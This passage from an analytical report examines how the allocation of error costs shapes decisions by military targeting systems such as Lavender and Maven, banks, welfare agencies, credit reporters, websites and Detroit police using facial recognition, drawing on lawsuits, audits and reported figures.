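The two tolerances also imply very different weights on a civilian's life. An army that accepts 15 bystander deaths for a 90% chance of killing one junior fighter treats each civilian death as at most about 6% as bad as the fighter's death is good. By the earlier formula, that weight would justify attacking a lone suspect who had only a 6% chance of being a fighter. The suspects Lavender marked had a far higher chance on average, although those just over the cut-off may have been much less likely to be fighters than the average. Concern for the suspects therefore can't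 easily explain the 90%. The legal duty to aim at fighters might explain it. A limited supply of bombs might too, since the officer who described the moving bar said it would be a shame to waste bombs on civil defence workers.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify fighters or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and that it assessed civilian harm for each strike. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, far more than in earlier conflicts. The military told the newspaper that its rules had changed but remained lawful. The Times report supports Abraham's account of the bystander limits, but the 10% error rate still comes from anonymous officers.

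Later counts don't establish the error rate either. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) cites the outlet's earlier finding that Israel had repeatedly hit Palestinians with no connection to Hamas, which shows that misidentification happened but not how often. In August 2025 The Guardian and +972 reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead that May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. On those figures, 17% of the dead were named fighters. The military disputed the figures, which omit fighters the army could not name and don't separate wrongly identified targets from bystanders.

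### American limits

The United States has also put a number on bystander deaths. Its casualty cut-off value was the expected number of civilian deaths above which an officer needed a superior's approval for a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq the value was 30, and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had to approve anything higher. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and he approved them all, The New York Times reported that year. Such a cut-off determines who takes responsibility for the deaths but does not cap them. It may still discourage some requests, because asking takes time. In the later war against Islamic State the value was at first close to zero for most strikes, but in 2016 the military began to allow some that might kill up to ten civilians, according to USA Today.

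In May 2013, President Obama set a much stricter standard for strikes in places outside active war zones, such as Yemen and Somalia. Officials needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. The guidance did not define near certainty as a percentage.

Paul Lushenko, Shyam Raman and Sarah Kreps studied drone strikes in Pakistan before and after 2013 and concluded that the 2013 targeting standard reduced civilian deaths without harming national security. The standard probably explains only part of the decline. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's counts of civilian deaths there had already fallen steeply between 2010 and 2012, as the number of strikes fell. Counts of civilian deaths are also disputed. The US government put non-combatant deaths at between 64 and 116 in 473 strikes outside war zones from 2009 to 2015, or roughly one for every four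 to seven strikes, while outside groups' estimates ran from 200 to more than 900.

A strict standard also can't correct for missing information. In January 2015 an American drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, one American and one Italian. Obama said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had shown no sign of them.

President Trump's 2017 rules required only "reasonable certainty" that the target was present, and in some countries set a lower standard for harm to adult men than to women and children. President Biden tightened the rules in 2022, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth loosened them again in early 2025. American tolerance for error changed direction four times in 12 years, although foreign civilians were no more able to make the United States bear the consequences of its errors in 2013 or 2022 than in 2017 or 2025. A change in who bore those consequences therefore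 can't easily explain the shifts, which probably reflect the views of whoever held office. Similarly, the students who judged thefts in the Bonn experiment reached very different verdicts when none of them bore the consequences of a mistake.

### The civilian-harm office

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm. By February 2025 it had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. That month two senior officials proposed to close or greatly shrink the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the office central to the plan. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but by then the programme's steering committee had stopped meeting, staff had left, and the Army had stopped paying for a database that would have recorded civilian harm in a standard form.

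The Intercept (2026) reports that the centre shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, cut its own civilian-casualty team from ten people to one, according to a Politico story cited by The Daily Beast. The inspector general warned that the department might no longer comply with federal law. The under secretary for policy replied that reviews were under way and rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan.

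Saving money is an unlikely reason for the cuts. The legal website Just Security reports that the department had estimated the programme's needs at $72.8 million. That would buy about 36 Tomahawk cruise missiles at roughly $2 million each. Just Security also reports that the department's $1.5 trillion budget request for 2027 seems to contain no dedicated funding for the programme.

### The school at Minab

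On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media report 182 deaths. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials.

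The original error was in the data. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it, but a fence separated the two by 2016, according to The New York Times (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report that relays American coverage of the inquiry, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. The military therefore had a record of the changes for seven years that was missing from its main database.

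People then approved the strike without checking. Cohen's sources in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. This undercuts a more forgiving account in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, which suggests that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target. The reviewers may not have known about the school, but if Cohen's sources are right, their commanders knew the information was old.

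The software's role is less clear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to 凤凰网, while Palantir, Maven's developer, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. Semafor's sources blame people, not AI. These accounts are consistent if Maven passed on a bad record and staff assumed it had also checked the record. The developer and the deployer each seem to have relied on the other to do that check.

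The commanders accepted old records unchecked, so they tolerated an error rate they did not know. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If rechecking one target against recent images took two hours, 50 analysts could recheck 1,000 in a week. The United States helped choose the date of the attack, so it could probably have allowed a week for this, unless a brief opportunity, such as the chance to kill Iran's leader, determined the timing. Software could also do some of the checking. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target lists with public maps.

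AI has made errors of its own elsewhere. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme circulated through the US military in spring 2026. Staff had used AI to produce the report, and the military had already begun to plan a response. Maven also used to recognise objects correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, according to 2024 Pentagon figures quoted by Air Force Times. Current versions may do much better. Better recognition would not have saved the school, however, because Maven could identify a building correctly and still take its purpose from an old record.

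Intelligence analysts almost always carry out a full review of the evidence after a notable strike, but by early July nobody had ordered one for Minab, Cohen reports. One source said that leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when such a review contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites and the head of the agency that wrote it later lost his job. Another official said that the separate inquiry was meant to replace the review. If the first source is right, leaders had a personal reason not to look for errors, regardless of who bore the harm.

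By September, Central Command had tightened its targeting rules and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). It did so without a lawsuit, which suggests that information or publicity can lead a military deployer to change its procedures. Outsiders can't judge whether the new checks work without a published count of errors before and after. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would prevent such harm, and so don't get them.

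### What a mistaken strike costs the attacker

Foreign civilians can almost never sue. The United States keeps its immunity from damages claims that arise abroad or from wartime combat, and its courts usually treat the choice of targets as a political question they should not decide. In 2017, a federal appeals court relied on that doctrine to dismiss a case brought on behalf of two Yemenis killed in a 2012 drone strike. Israeli law exempts acts of war from liability and separately bars most claims from Gaza. The chance of a successful claim, *q* in the earlier model, is therefore close to zero.

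American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan could instead make condolence payments, which express sympathy without admitting fault. These were usually capped at $2,500 for a death. The family of an American service member who dies on duty receives a death gratuity of $100,000, 40 times as much. If a death does $10 million of harm, a little below the value American regulators use, a $2,500 payment gives the military a cost share of 0.00025. At the running example's values, the payment alone would discourage a strike only if the chance of a correct target were below about 0.2%. Congress has authorised up to $3 million a year for such payments since 2020, but the Pentagon has spent little of it. After Minab, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) pointed to the duty to compensate for unlawful harm.

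Retaliation probably makes militaries bear more of the harm from their errors than payments do. Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro compared violence across Iraqi districts from 2004 to 2009 and found that insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. They argue that civilians punish whoever harmed them by giving or withholding information about insurgents. The reaction against the coalition did not appear in districts with mixed populations, so it depended on local loyalties. In an earlier paper with Joseph Felter and Radha Iyengar, they estimated that a typical incident in Afghanistan, in which NATO-led forces caused two civilian casualties, led to six more violent incidents in an average district over the next six weeks.

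Daniel Silverman found that condolence payments in Iraq were followed by less insurgent violence. If the payments caused the decline, commanders stood to gain from making them even without a legal duty. But commanders chose where to pay, and they may have favoured places where violence was already falling.

Harm to civilians doesn't always provoke retaliation. Jason Lyall found that after Russian forces shelled Chechen villages, about a quarter fewer insurgent attacks came from those villages than from similar ones that were not shelled. An army willing to terrorise a population may therefore suffer few consequences from its errors. Losing tips from local people also matters much less in an air and missile campaign like the one against Iran, because the attacker has no patrols that depend on them.

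Joint Staff and command officials told the US Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General that misidentifying targets wastes munitions, and that cutting the civilian-harm programme risks more local resistance and longer conflicts. The political appointees who proposed the cuts would face few of these consequences themselves.

A missed threat, by contrast, can kill the deployer's own people within minutes. In 1987 the American frigate Stark failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. The Navy removed the captain from command and reprimanded him. The next year another American warship, the Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Its captain kept his command and later received a medal for his service in command. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and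 in 1996 the two governments settled the case, with $61.8 million going to the families of the 248 Iranians killed. That is about $250,000 for each death, 100 times the usual condolence payment.

The pattern recurred in Kabul in August 2021. A suicide bomber at the airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, American forces who feared a second attack followed an aid worker's car, apparently mistook his water containers for explosives, and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Voters might not have demanded discipline, because Americans weighed their own soldiers' lives so heavily in the survey about a war with Iran. But most of the airport bomber's victims were Afghans, so a commander who valued every life equally would also have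 feared missing a second bomber.

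## Comparisons where the cost of errors fell on different parties

Police forces, benefit agencies and armies have mostly left the people they flag to bear the harm from false positives. Banking, food aid, credit reporting and online copyright offer better tests of how much it matters who bears the harm, because the law has placed it on different parties for similar mistakes in different places or years. None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment, and each has at least one serious rival explanation.

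### Disputed cash withdrawals

When a customer says that someone else withdrew money from their account at a cash machine, the bank has to decide whether to believe them. A false positive is an honest customer whom the bank treats as mistaken or dishonest. Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) explains that the consequences of that mistake in the early 1990s depended on the country. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. British banks told customers that the bank's systems were never at fault, so the customer must be lying, mistaken or the victim of a friend or relative.

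British banks had little idea how often their cash machine transactions went wrong. In June 1992 a minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million transactions made each day. Under pressure from a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, that estimate rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000, or about 300 a day. Branch staff sent complainants away and the banks kept no central record of complaints, so nobody could check these estimates.

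Rejecting complaints probably also increased fraud, because dishonest employees could steal cards and PINs knowing that the bank would blame the customer. Most of the resulting withdrawals happened near the victim's home, which the banks took as proof that the customer had been careless.

American banks paid little for the rule that protected their customers. Anderson cites an estimate that false claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year, and says the rule encouraged banks to adopt encryption and video cameras. *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) adds that banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where customers bore the burden of proof, grew careless and later suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security than these banks and still had less fraud, so higher spending can't explain the difference.

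Other national differences might explain the contrast between British and American banks. Britain had a few large banks, while the United States had thousands of small ones, which may have worried more about losing customers. American security was also far from perfect. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own transactions, but only about 300 processing centres had bought the recommended device for protecting PINs by late 1990. The 1993 paper doesn't compare fraud rates at similar banks in the two countries, and Anderson was advising customers who were suing the British banks. The paper makes a good case that British banks were careless, but a weaker one that the refund rule accounts for the difference.

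### Scam payments in Britain

A rule now makes British payment firms, most of them banks, pay for the opposite error, the false negative. In an authorised payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Firms screen payments and hold suspicious ones, so a false negative is a scam that goes through and a false positive is a legitimate payment that the firm delays or blocks. Since 7 October 2024, firms have had to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half.

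Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, estimates that the value of these scams in the rule's first year was about 21% below its 2023 level, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms reimbursed rose only from 54% to 65%, but some firms faced much larger changes than this average, which may help explain the size of the response. Many had reimbursed few victims before, and liability for incoming scams was new to all of them.

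The reductions were largest where the rule had added most to a firm's potential costs. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scams cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. One firm said its chief executive had led a review of its controls because of the new liability, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Chance alone is unlikely to have halved the rate at all five of the worst firms, although firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to look better in the next, and some were catching up from a low standard.

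The main difficulty is that the rule applied to every firm at once, so there are no unaffected firms to compare them with. Some fraud may also have moved to payments abroad, which the rule does not cover. Losses to scams involving those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the increase would cancel about half of the £73 million.

Nobody knows how many more legitimate payments firms now delay. Frontier Economics reports that firms supplied no comparable figures on false positives, payments held or legitimate payments delayed. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before", while another said it now stopped fewer legitimate payments because its controls had improved. The government also gave firms more time to investigate. They may now hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable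 grounds to suspect fraud (Financial Conduct Authority, 2024).

A cryptocurrency lobby group estimates that British banks block or delay 40% of payments to crypto exchanges, DL News reports. The figure is often quoted, but it is poor evidence of the reimbursement rule's effect because the rule doesn't cover payments to crypto exchanges. The group also has an interest in the result, and some of the blocked payments were presumably scams.

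The rule could easily make firms too cautious. Suppose that holding an honest £1,000 payment does £20 of harm, of which the firm bears £4 through complaints and lost business. A firm that expects to lose £50 from a missed scam will hold up to 12 honest payments to stop one scam. If a missed scam costs it £500, it will hold up to 125. The limit that minimizes everyone's combined losses is 50, so the firm would go from holding too few payments to too many. Real firms' numbers may be very different, but a regulator can't tell without data on false positives.

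### Penalties for overpaying benefits

American states run welfare programmes largely with federal money, and federal officials check a sample of their cases for mistakes. From 1981, states could lose federal funds if their excess payments went over a limit, according to *Managing Welfare* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. States faced hardly any penalty for false positives, which here means wrongly refusing eligible families.

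By 1984, error rates in cash welfare, Medicaid and food stamps had fallen to nearly half their original levels. Penalties can't explain the whole fall, because GAO measures it from when the checks began, in 1973 for cash welfare and 1978 for the other two programmes. But federal officials threatened penalties in 1973, so states may have started to respond before they could lose any money.

The political scientists Evelyn Brodkin and Michael Lipsky argued in 1983 that the checks had restricted eligible people's access to welfare. Offices could reduce overpayments by demanding more documents and refusing people who missed a deadline or lacked a form. The official error rate did not count families that received nothing, so it improved even if the people refused were eligible. Lipsky later called such practices "bureaucratic disentitlement", and theory predicts them when an audit is one-sided.

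In *Charles Dickens Meets Franz Kafka*, the anthropologist Anna Lou Dehavenon named quality control among the causes of "churning", in which New York City closed benefit cases for administrative reasons and later reopened them. A quick reopening suggests the family had probably been eligible all along. But Congress also tightened welfare eligibility in 1981, so some of the extra refusals in that decade were correct under the new law, and nobody had a reliable national count of the wrongful ones.

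Later research on food stamps provides firmer evidence. Nader Kabbani and Parke Wilde studied states that made recipients prove their eligibility more often during the 1990s. More frequent checks reduced payment errors but also reduced participation, particularly among working families. Some who left may no longer have qualified, but others probably gave up because of the extra paperwork.

### Food aid after the 2025 law

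A federal law passed in July 2025 greatly increased what states can owe for payment errors in food stamps, now called SNAP. The federal government has always paid the full cost of the benefits. From October 2027, a state will owe nothing if its payment error rate is below 6%, 5% of the benefits if the rate is between 6% and 8%, 10% if it is between 8% and 10%, and 15% if it is higher. The national rate for the 2025 financial year was 10.62%, according to the USDA (2026), the federal department that runs the programme.

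Both overpayments and underpayments count towards SNAP's payment error rate. Wrongful refusals and closures count towards a separate "case and procedural error rate" (Kansas Legislative Research Department, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Quality Control*, 2026), which does not affect what a state owes. A state may therefore owe money for paying a family $100 too little, but not for wrongly paying it nothing.

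States don't always gain by refusing people, though. *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) points out that the rate is total errors divided by total benefits paid, so every family a state pays correctly lowers it. Suppose a state's error rate is 10%. Enrolling a pensioner with a fixed income, whose benefit the state expects to get wrong by 2%, lowers the rate. Enrolling a waiter whose hours change every week, with an expected error of 20%, raises it even if he is clearly eligible. The formula rewards states for turning away people with irregular earnings, the same kind of people whom averaging harmed in Michigan and Australia.

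For people already enrolled, the formula slightly favours overpaying over underpaying. If a state owes a family $300 and pays $400, the error is 25% of the amount paid, but if it pays $200, the error is 50%. Mistakes of $58 a month or less don't count if the family is eligible.

Small differences in the error rate can be expensive. Kansas's 2024 rate of 9.98% would have cost it about $40.8 million, and a rate of 10% would have cost roughly $20 million more. The rates come from samples of cases, and *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) finds that states' shares will fluctuate considerably from year to year by chance alone. A state near a limit may therefore demand more proof than it would if auditors could measure its errors exactly.

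### Arizona and the other states

The number of Americans receiving food aid fell from 42.2 million in May 2025 to 36.6 million a year later. Mulvihill, Lichtenberg and Schuettler (2026) report in *Food stamp enrollment plunges* that the number in Arizona fell by 55% between April 2025 and April 2026, the largest drop in the country. Arizona had set a goal of an error rate below 6%, and started to demand more documents and check incomes more often. If the state had to pay 15% of the cost of its food benefits, it would owe about $293 million a year, about four times the $70 million it spent running the programme in 2023. The governor's press secretary told ProPublica that the state had taken "difficult but necessary steps" to avoid such bills.

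Some of the people who lost benefits were eligible. A spokesman for Arizona's benefits agency admitted that extra verification had created "real barriers for applicants". One Phoenix mother lost her benefits in January because officials wanted more documents. They approved her again in May, then asked for more documents.

But other things changed at the same time. The law extended work requirements to more people, and the agency told ABC15 that changes to those rules were a significant cause of case closures. Arizona had also cut the number of employees who review applications from 1,370 to 880 in the year before the law took effect, according to the Cato Institute. An agency that loses over a third of its reviewers will delay and refuse eligible people even if it has no reason to prefer one error to another.

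A comparison between states can partly separate these causes. A temporary clause delays payment for states with error rates above 13.33%, so states already above that level had little reason to improve in the first year. States between 6% and 13.33% had the most to gain from improving. Corinth compared the drop in the number of households on food aid in each group between June 2025 and April 2026.

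| State's error rate in 2024 | Incentive to reduce errors | Average fall in households |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Moderate | 7.0% |
| 6% to 13.33% | Strong | 10.3% |
| Above 13.33% | Weak or none | 7.2% |

Without Arizona, the average for the middle group is 9.0%. The differences are in the direction expected from the incentive, but they aren't statistically significant and disappear when larger states are given more weight. Corinth's result is a good reason to doubt that the penalties explain most of the national decline. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, or one common to all states, since every state will face the same rule within a few years. It also can't separate eligible families from ineligible ones, so wrongful refusals would be a much better measure than the total number of recipients.

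Most states are trying less drastic ways to get payments right. In a survey by an association of state agencies, 74% of the 39 that replied had revised their interviews and added more probing questions. Many also plan to assign more staff to preventing errors, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). More questions can prevent both overpayments and underpayments, but they give applicants more chances to fail for lack of a document.

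Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns about past* (2026) describes software, built on a Google system, that reads cases and flags discrepancies before the state pays. Officials hope to scan every case and send the riskiest to staff, who make the decisions. One official said the tool could find the cases "most likely for fraud", although payment errors also include honest mistakes by claimants and the agency. Michigan's MiDAS system confused such mistakes with fraud, and the results were terrible.

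The new software could help claimants if it finds underpayments as readily as overpayments. The number of households on food aid in Michigan fell by 7.1% up to April 2026, less than the national 9.9%, so there is no early sign of mass refusals. But officials announced the tool only in March. The payment error rate would not show whether the tool leads staff to refuse eligible families, so Michigan would also have to watch its procedural error rate.

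### False terrorist alerts on credit reports

TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting companies, sold lenders an alert that appeared when an applicant's name matched a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people Americans may not do business with. A lender that deals with someone on the list risks a heavy fine, so lenders had a strong reason to want every match caught, while a false alert mainly hurt the applicant.

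TransUnion compared only first and last names, although it usually had the applicant's date of birth. It matched people more carefully for its main product, where a mistake could mislead a lender about a borrower's debts. There, it used more than a name to decide whose file a loan or an unpaid debt belonged in.

In 2005, a TransUnion alert delayed Sandra Cortez for hours when she tried to buy a car in Colorado. The alert had matched her with a Colombian woman who had a similar name and was 27 years younger. In 2007, a jury awarded Cortez $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages, and the judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. TransUnion argued that the credit reporting law did not apply to these alerts, but a federal appeals court disagreed in August 2010.

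Six months later, a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of another false alert. By then TransUnion had started telling people who asked for their credit files about the alerts, in a separate letter that called them a "potential match", but it still compared only names. The company sent such letters to 8,185 people over about seven months, and Ramirez sued on their behalf. At that pace, the $150,000 Cortez won comes to roughly $10 for each person flagged in a year, which gave TransUnion little financial reason to change its software.

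The Ramirez case threatened to cost far more. In 2017 a jury awarded the group over $60 million, about $7,300 per person, and an appeals court later reduced the total to about $40 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 people whose alerts had gone to a lender or other business could sue in federal court over the careless matching. The case settled for $9 million in 2022. The ruling cut the expected cost of a false alert that stays in a company's files, even though it may reach a lender later. The judgments concern alerts from 2011, so they don't show how the company's matching changed after the larger award.

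The most plausible rival explanation for TransUnion's slow response is legal uncertainty. Until August 2010 the company could hope to win its appeal, and it may have needed more than a few months to rebuild the product after it lost. Stricter matching can also miss real matches, since entries on the government's list can lack birth dates or list several spellings of a name. But TransUnion could have dropped matches with clearly different birth dates at little risk, and it had known about the problem since the Cortez suit began.

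### Copyright complaints online

American copyright law gives websites a similar one-sided incentive. If a website promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains, it is safe from damages, which can reach $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies. If it leaves the material up, it may lose that protection. A website that removes a lawful post in good faith owes the user almost nothing, as long as it follows the procedure for appeals.

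In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined about 1,800 complaints, drawn at random from more than 108 million. Just over 4% named material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, which would mean about 4.5 million such mistakes in the whole set. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity, for example because the use might have been legal. In a separate sample of complaints about Google's image search, 70% were questionable, although a single person had sent many of them.

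These figures measure doubtful complaints, not wrongful removals, since a website can reject a complaint. Tests with fake complaints come closer to measuring wrongful removals. In 2004, the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom put a text from 1871, long out of copyright, on ten internet providers' servers and then complained about it from a free email account. Seven of the ten removed it. In a similar test by Oxford researchers, a British provider quickly removed a chapter by John Stuart Mill, who died in 1873. An American provider first asked for the formal declaration that American law requires, and the researchers went no further. The test covered only one provider from each country, so it proves little, but requiring a declaration may be an easy way to discourage false complaints, because it puts some of the risk on the complainant.

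Few users contest removals. YouTube's automatic system made about 722 million copyright claims in the first half of 2021, and uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them. Uploaders won about 60% of those disputes. Some of the uploaders who didn't dispute a claim had surely copied the material, but as with food stamp hearings, a low rate of appeals is weak evidence that the decisions were right.

Websites might honour most complaints even if they bore the harm from both kinds of error, because checking millions of complaints by hand is expensive and most of them probably concern real piracy. If the only wrong complaints are the 4% that plainly name the wrong material, a site that accepts every complaint removes about 23 infringing items for each lawful one.

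A laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec avoids this problem because the experimenters controlled the payoffs. Participants who played websites removed too much lawful material, and those who played the creators of that material complained too rarely. Both happened less when creators could appeal to an outside referee, whom the website had to pay if it lost. This is the most direct evidence here that making a deployer pay for its false positives reduces them, although the stakes were small.

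### Direction and size

Organisations in all five comparisons generally took more care over errors they had to pay for, but the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The British scam figures give the best estimate, a fall of about a fifth overall and of more than half at the firms with the worst records of incoming scams. By contrast, a cost of around $10 per false alert seems to have led to little more than a letter from TransUnion.

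Most of this evidence concerns penalties for misses. Scam reimbursement, welfare audits and copyright law all make the deployer pay for what it fails to catch. They show that deployers respond to costs, but not how far false positives would fall if deployers had to pay for those instead. Only the cash machine and TransUnion comparisons test this outside a laboratory, and neither provides a reliable before-and-after error rate.

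Pressure to reduce one type of error has probably increased the other in welfare, where there is evidence from several decades, and in online copyright. The same may have happened in British payments, but firms have not supplied the figures needed to tell. Cameras at cash machines avoid this trade-off because they help banks both refund honest customers and catch dishonest ones. American banks had a reason to install them because they lost money whenever they could not prove who had made a withdrawal.

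## What changed after lawsuits and new liability rules

A lawsuit usually targets one deployer, so its effect should show in what that deployer does next. Detroit is the best documented case because its police report every facial recognition search to a civilian board.

### Three arrests in Detroit

Detroit police bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a written policy, BridgeDetroit reports. Their first policy, in 2019, already treated a match as only a lead and required a supervisor to approve it. Three people have sued over wrongful arrests. Michael Oliver, arrested in 2019 over a stolen phone, sued in September 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. Robert Williams, arrested in January 2020 over watches stolen from a shop, sued in April 2021. He at first wanted only an apology and better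 rules, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all*, so the city could probably have avoided his lawsuit for little money.

The number of searches rose despite these two lawsuits. Police ran 115 in 2020, and the results in the Detroit Police Department's *Annual Report on Facial Recognition, 2021* (2022) add up to 139 for 2021.

The third case began with a carjacking in January 2023. The victim had spent hours with a woman before it happened. A petrol station camera filmed her the next day, and police ran her face through facial recognition software. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes what followed. The software returned 73 candidates. An examiner narrowed them to one, Porcha Woodruff, and an analyst and a manager confirmed the choice. The victim then picked Woodruff's photograph,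 which was eight years old, from a line-up. A detective requested an arrest warrant, which a captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved.

Seven officials had handled the match or the warrant without catching the mistake. Police had another lead from a man they found driving the stolen car, who had told them that the woman in the picture was a Facebook friend and had given them a name.

The detective realised as soon as she met Woodruff that police had the wrong person, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman on the video was not. But the detective believed she could not disregard a valid warrant. Woodruff spent the day in custody and was then treated in hospital for contractions, and the charges lasted almost three more weeks.

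Woodruff sued in August 2023. Within days the police chief announced that two captains would have to review warrants in facial recognition cases and that officers could not use images from a face search in a line-up (Insurance Journal, 2023). The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023), a revised policy dated 10 August, required officers to establish probable cause by other methods and get written approval from two commanders.

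These changes might not have prevented Woodruff's arrest. Her line-up used a different photograph from the one the search found, so a ban on images from the search would not have covered it. The new policy also listed eyewitness testimony among the other acceptable methods, and that testimony could include a witness's choice from a line-up.

### What the settlement added

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 and paid him $300,000, as White reports in *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The payment was about an eighth of the $2.4 million the police had spent on facial recognition. The city did not admit liability.

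The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) also bars police from arresting someone, or requesting a warrant, based only on a match or on a match and a line-up. Police must have independent evidence against a person before they hold a line-up. This closes the gap in the August 2023 policy.

Officers must attach a report on the match to any warrant request. The report must describe flaws in the suspect's picture and state how many other photographs of the matched person are in the database. That number helps a prosecutor judge the match, because resemblance to one old photograph is less convincing if the software did not match five newer ones of the same person.

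Some of the protections predated the settlement. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition Presentation to BOPC* (2024), from three months earlier, describes the need for corroborating evidence and line-ups run by an officer who doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect. The settlement mainly added the stricter line-up rule and a court-enforceable guarantee that police would not weaken the protections for four years. British police chiefs, who had made no such commitment, withdrew their higher threshold after a month.

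The settlement also required an audit of every arrest or warrant that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023. Auditors had to record what independent evidence police had in each case and tell prosecutors if there was none. The audit could have provided the first systematic count of unsupported arrests in Detroit. Police told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that they had completed it, but did not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

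### Did the settlement reduce the searches?

Facial recognition searches by Detroit police fell from about 100 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Two editions of the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2023), from June and October, show that most of the fall came before the department introduced stricter rules after the settlement, though the police credit those rules for it.

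| Period | Searches | Searches per week | Share producing a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | 2.2 | 60% |
| 2021 | 139 | 2.7 | 68% |
| 1 January to 25 June 2023 | 69 | 2.7 | 43% |
| 26 June to 15 October 2023 | 23 | 1.4 | 30% |
| 16 October to 31 December 2023 | about 8 | 0.7 | not known |
| 2024 | 28 | 0.5 | not known |
| 2025 | 9 | 0.2 | 11% |

Nearly four-fifths of the fall in weekly searches between early 2023 and 2025 had happened by the end of 2023, six months before the settlement. If police kept their earlier pace until the new policy of 10 August, they ran only about 0.6 searches a week from then until mid-October, close to the rate for the rest of the year. That is consistent with a sudden drop in August, but the reports are not detailed enough to confirm it.

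Discovering the error does not seem to have been enough to reduce searches much. The detective knew in February that Woodruff was innocent, but police ran 33 searches between April and late June, almost as many as the 36 in the first three months of the year. Searches fell only around the time of the lawsuit, the publicity and the new policy, which came within days of each other, so their effects can't be separated.

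The end of software spending doesn't explain the drop in searches. Detroit police say they have paid no facial recognition vendor since 2022, but they can search through the Michigan State Police system at no cost to the city, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. They were still running 2.7 searches a week in early 2023. Crime also fell too little to explain the drop. Homicides fell by about a fifth between 2023 and 2024, from 252 to 203, while searches fell by 72%.

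The figures may omit some searches. The department says its reports include searches that the state police run on its behalf. BridgeDetroit asked the state for records that could confirm this but had not received them by publication.

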